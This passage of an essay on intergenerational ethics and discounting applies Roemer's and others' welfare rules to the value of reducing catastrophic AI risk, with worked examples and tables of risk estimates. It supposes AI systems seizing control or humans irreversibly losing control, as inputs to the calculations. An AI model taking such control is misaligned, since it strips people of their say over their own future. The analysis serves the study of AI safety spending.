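Growth seems well worth a loss of less than 1%, at least if the model is roughly right. But Roemer concedes that he has no ethical theory of how to choose the growth rate. His appeal to people's hopes for their descendants sounds odd after he refused to let parental altruism determine the weights on later generations. The two positions are consistent if a generation may waive its own right to equal welfare but not anyone else's. This will not satisfy a critic who thinks we have a duty to accept the loss so that everyone after us can live far better.

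### Equity without pure maximin

Asheim and Zuber seek a middle way by discounting by rank instead of time. They line up everyone who might live, from worst-off to best-off, and give less weight to people further along the line. Someone with a 90% chance of existing takes up nine-tenths of a place. The weight at position r is e^(−kr), where k is the rank discount rate, and a person's total weight is the area under this curve across her place.

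Suppose k is 0.5, for illustration, and the two people are the same as before. On the path with utilities of 10 and 4, the second person is worse off, so she comes first in the line and gets a weight of 0.72. The first person gets 0.50, and the path scores 7.9. The equal path scores 8.6, so Asheim and Zuber's rule ranks these two paths as maximin does. But a path with utilities of 6.9 and 20 scores 14.2, so the rule ranks it above the equal path, while maximin ranks it below because the first person makes a small sacrifice.

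As k approaches zero, the weights become the probabilities of existence and the rule becomes Stern's. If k is positive and welfare rises over time, extinction risk and rank both reduce the weight on later people. If welfare falls, rank increases their weight. Asheim and Zuber acknowledge a serious drawback in that the ranking depends partly on how people would have fared in outcomes that never happened. A planner who follows the rule may later want to abandon her own plan.

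Piacquadio (2015), in *The Ethics of Intergenerational Risk*, observes that some inequality between generations is unavoidable because people alive today have to decide how much to save before they know how productive later technology will be. He therefore compares each generation's welfare with a reference path, which is the path an egalitarian society would choose given what it can know at each date. Moving welfare from a generation above its reference level to one below its own counts as improving equity, after adjusting for the chance that each generation exists. He leaves open how strongly society should favor such transfers, with maximin relative to the reference path as the extreme case.

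In Piacquadio's approach, the chance of extinction still lowers the weight on later generations, but the gradual arrival of information raises it, because later generations face inequalities that are harder to counteract. The welfare of later people can count for less or more than ours, depending on which effect is larger.

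## What the model implies for discounting and catastrophic AI risk

Longtermists, who think the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions today, argue that even a small reduction in the risk of human extinction is enormously valuable because so many people could live later. One objection is that something else could wipe out humanity before those people are born. On this view, we should discount the loss of later generations, and preventing an AI catastrophe is worth less than longtermists say. The philosopher David Thorstad develops a version of this objection in *High risk, low reward*, a paper in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*.

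Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre wrote about climate change, not AI, so we have to infer what their model implies for the objection. The model supports the objection's premise, because a utilitarian Observer weights each generation by its chance of existing, but it gives much less support to the conclusion.

### Risks that policy can change

The model's main limitation is that it treats p as exogenous, an assumption Roemer himself thinks is unreasonable. The model therefore can't represent the purpose of spending on AI safety, which is to lower the chance of extinction.

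Suppose two generations would each have a utility of 7, but there is a 10% chance that the second will never exist. The utilitarian total is 7 + 0.9 × 7 = 13.3. The first generation can remove the danger by giving up 0.5 units of utility. The second generation would then be certain to exist, so the total would rise to 6.5 + 7 = 13.5, and a utilitarian planner should accept the policy. A planner who treats 0.9 as a fixed discount factor would wrongly value the policy at 6.5 + 0.9 × 7 = 12.8 and reject it.

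In Roemer's framework, a hazard that policy can remove belongs in the feasible set Z, as one of the consequences of each policy. Only the hazard that remains whatever the planner does can serve as a fixed discount rate.

Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, start with Stern's extinction risk of 0.1% a year and add a further risk for each degree of warming above 1°C. They compare business as usual with a policy that limits warming to 3°C. In one set of calculations they leave out all other climate damage, so the policy lowers consumption and its only benefit is a lower risk of extinction. A total utilitarian prefers business as usual if warming doesn't affect the risk, but prefers the policy if each degree adds one chance in ten million a year, the smallest effect they tested. An average utilitarian, who doesn't value a larger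 total population for its own sake, prefers the policy only if each degree adds at least about three chances in a million a year.

These thresholds depend on the very distant future. Méjean and colleagues have to run the calculation over 10,000 years, because a shorter horizon leaves out much of the benefit of survival and can make business as usual look better. Nobody can forecast consumption that far ahead, so the exact thresholds are not very reliable. We can be more confident about the reason for the reversal, which is that a policy can be worth its cost because it makes later people more likely to exist.

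Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that a higher risk of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. In their model, a planner with a constant population discounts the future at a rate equal to the extinction risk. Individual deaths do not add to this rate because births replace the people who die, which cannot happen after extinction. People who come to think extinction is more likely therefore become more impatient and invest less in the future, including in prevention. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for measures that people believe will lower the risk. Most AI safety spending falls under this exception because the people who fund it believe it will do so. The paradox applies better to schools and railways, which are useful only if humanity survives but do little to help it survive.

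### What survival is worth under each rule

How much the Observer should give up to lower p depends on her ethical rule. Suppose every generation has the same utility, u. Humanity lasts 1/p generations on average, so a utilitarian values its history at u/p. A sustainabilitarian gives every history a score of u, however long it is. An extended Rawlsian adds θu for each generation after the first, which gives u(1 + θ(1 − p)/p).

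If a policy halved p from 5% to 2.5% per generation but permanently lowered welfare, the expected length of history would double from 20 generations to 40.

| Rule | Value at p = 5% | Value at p = 2.5% | Largest permanent cut in u she would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 20u | 40u | 50% |
| Extended Rawlsian, θ = 0.1 | 2.9u | 4.9u | 41% |
| Sustainabilitarian (maximin) | u | u | 0% |

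The sustainabilitarian would give up nothing to double the expected length of human history. Her indifference to lowering the extinction risk p follows from the rule itself, and would remain in an economy with no education. By contrast, the central theorem lets her ignore p when dividing resources only because education is so productive.

The sustainabilitarian may prefer an earlier extinction if welfare is going to fall. On the path with utilities of 10 and 4, her expected minimum utility is 4.6 when the first generation has a 10% chance of being the last, and 7 when it has a 50% chance. She therefore prefers the higher risk, even if the second generation's lives would be well worth living.

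This matters for AI because a takeover might not kill everyone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI systems seize control and leave all later generations with a utility of 10 instead of 95. The expected minimum falls from 95 to 86.5. If the takeover instead ended humanity after the present generation had lived out its life, the expected minimum would stay at 95. The sustainabilitarian therefore considers disempowerment worse than extinction. A utilitarian considers extinction worse if a life at 10 is better than no life.

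In the model, extinction happens between generations, so it shortens nobody's life. An AI catastrophe probably would shorten lives, which gives even the sustainabilitarian a reason to prevent it. If it halved the lifetime utility of the people then alive, a 10% risk would reduce the expected minimum by 5%, and she would accept a permanent welfare cut of up to 5% to remove the risk. She would accept the cut only to protect the people who would otherwise die, since the loss of people who would never be born gives her no reason to.

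### A one-off risk from AI

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI ends humanity after the present generation, on top of a background extinction risk p of 2.5% per generation. Without the AI risk, the expected number of later generations is 0.975/0.025 = 39. If each has utility u, a utilitarian values removing the AI risk at 10% of 39u, or 3.9u. If she instead discounted welfare at Nordhaus's 1.5% a year, she would value all later generations together at about 2.2u, and removing the risk at only 0.22u.

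The second figure is about eighteen times smaller, but it is still more than a fifth of the present generation's lifetime welfare. Most of the difference disappears if later generations share the loss. To remove the risk, the utilitarian would accept a permanent cut in welfare of 9.8% with the background p of 2.5%, and of 6.9% at Nordhaus's rate. A high discount rate matters most when people alive now bear the whole loss, because it reduces the weight on later losses as well as later benefits.

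These figures assume level welfare. If the utilitarian sum diverges, removing the 10% risk has infinite value, but so does removing a risk of one in a million. The utilitarian then can't use these values to decide how much to spend or which danger to tackle first. The extended Rawlsian chooses the level path in such an economy, so the value she places on removing a risk remains finite. With θ = 0.1, she values removing the AI risk at 0.39 of one generation's utility.

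### High risk and a short future

Thorstad argues that pessimism about existential risk greatly reduces the value of preventing it. The model shows how this can happen. If the background extinction risk p is 20% per generation instead of 2.5%, the expected number of later generations falls from 39 to 4. Removing the one-off AI risk is then worth 0.4 generations' utility instead of 3.9.

The same problem affects efforts to reduce the background risk. Suppose a policy removes that risk for the present generation only. With probability p it saves a future worth u/p, so the policy is worth p × u/p = u, whatever p is. A higher risk makes the policy more likely to save humanity, but it also shortens the future being saved, and the two effects cancel.

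Thorstad thinks the best reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that today's danger is temporary and that humanity will soon be very safe. He argues in *High risk, low reward* that this hypothesis lacks good support.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a similar idea for AI. The risk of nuclear war recurs for as long as the weapons exist. Superintelligent AI may instead be a *transition risk*, dangerous when it arrives but not necessarily afterwards. It may also be impossible to build. The essay concedes that some risk might remain after the transition unless a benign AI gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors.

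How long the danger lasts makes a large difference. Suppose the present generation faces a 20% risk of extinction and can remove that risk only during its own time.

| Risk to each later generation | Value of removing the present 20% risk |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1u |
| 2.5% (Stern's 0.1% a year) | 8u |
| 0.25% (a tenth of Stern's rate) | 80u |

The last row reflects a suggestion by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, whom the essay cites, that Stern's figure is at least ten times too high.

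The fall in risk doesn't have to be likely. If risk has a 10% chance of dropping to 0.25% and a 90% chance of staying at 20%, removing the present risk is still worth 0.2 × (0.1 × 400u + 0.9 × 5u) = 8.9u. Another reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, makes the general point that Thorstad's argument works only if the odds of risk ever falling to almost nothing are extremely low.

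This is a good answer to the claim that high risk makes prevention unimportant, but 8.9 generations' utility is not astronomical. To reach 1,000 generations' utility with the same 10% odds, the later risk would have to fall to about 0.002% per generation and stay there. Thorstad allows that reducing risk may be valuable, and his doubts that its value is astronomical remain reasonable.

### Estimates of AI risk and the model's limit

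According to Roemer, the sustainabilitarian can ignore extinction in his climate model with Llavador and Silvestre if the risk is below 0.24% a year. Figures for AI fall above and below this limit, but they don't all measure extinction.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes a one-off extinction risk of 1% over about a decade. He also cites an older survey of AI researchers, whose median estimates of existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Existential risk is broader than extinction risk because it also includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses two figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One is a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI if development proceeds at full speed for 18 months and reaches systems that outperform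 top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The other is a proposed legal limit on the existential risk that each leading company may create.

| Figure | What it measures | Equivalent annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Roemer's limit | Extinction | 0.24% |
| Jones, 1% over ten years | Extinction (an assumption) | 0.10% |
| Surveyed researchers, 5% or 10% | Existential catastrophe | 0.2% or 0.4%, if spread over 25 years |
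| Proposed limit, 1% a month | Existential risk from one company | 11% |
| Full-speed scenario, 75% over 18 months | Irreversible loss of control | 60% |

The theorem assumes a constant hazard, and a danger that lasts 18 months is not constant. The long-run hazard determines whether the utilitarian sum diverges. A temporary danger reduces the weight on every later generation by the same proportion, so it can't make an infinite sum finite.

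In the stripped-down economy, where skill is the only resource, the result also holds for some extinction risks that change over time. Suppose the Observer gives an extra unit of utility to only the first T generations. She saves just 1/20^T of the skill needed to give it to every generation, and she loses the benefit if humanity outlasts generation T. The equal path is therefore best if, for every T, the chance of outlasting generation T is at least 1/20^T. The required chance for the first generation is 5%, and even a 75% risk of extinction in that generation would leave a 25% chance of outlasting it. A sustainabilitarian could therefore still ignore that risk when sharing resources, provided the danger then passed.

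### Discounting in economic models of AI risk

Economists who model AI risk directly have found that the discount rate often matters less than other assumptions. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a technology that raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. For simplicity, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that the survivors then enjoy the higher consumption forever. The utility discount rate then cancels out, because it reduces the value of extra consumption and the value of lost lives by the same proportion.

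The elasticity of marginal utility doesn't cancel out in Jones's model. If it is 1, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to make people 55 times richer. If it is 2, extra wealth loses its value faster, and the best choice is to use AI for four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual extinction risk is 2%, it is best not to use AI at all in either case. Jones describes his risk figures as "completely made up", but the comparison shows that an argument about discounting alone can settle little.

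In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones discounts by about 1% a year, and his baseline gives future generations no weight. The case for spending rests on the benefit to people already alive. United States agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of this removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If he also counts a future population the size of today's, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP a year.

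Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend on AI safety averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Discounting future generations therefore can't by itself refute the case for AI safety spending, and doubts about whether the spending works are a more serious challenge.

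Gan makes this uncertainty the center of his model, in which AI developers divide their computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable and safety research. The risk is fully endogenous. Some of it builds up each month a dangerous system is in use, and some comes from each step to a more capable system. Slowing down adds to the first kind and leaves the second unchanged, so extra time helps only if developers use it well for safety research. In one scenario, a developer who does safety research first and then resumes development reduces the chance of losing control from 75% to 8%, but gives up 13% of the value of five years of AI services. This result assumes a minimum level of productivity in safety research that nobody has measured.

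Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question the assumption that stagnation is safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, growth can lower total risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people rich enough to pay more for safety. A sustainabilitarian who chooses level welfare, assuming that p will be the same on every path, could therefore prolong the danger if growth would have made humanity safer. A catastrophe that killed or disempowered a later generation would lower the minimum welfare she wants to protect.
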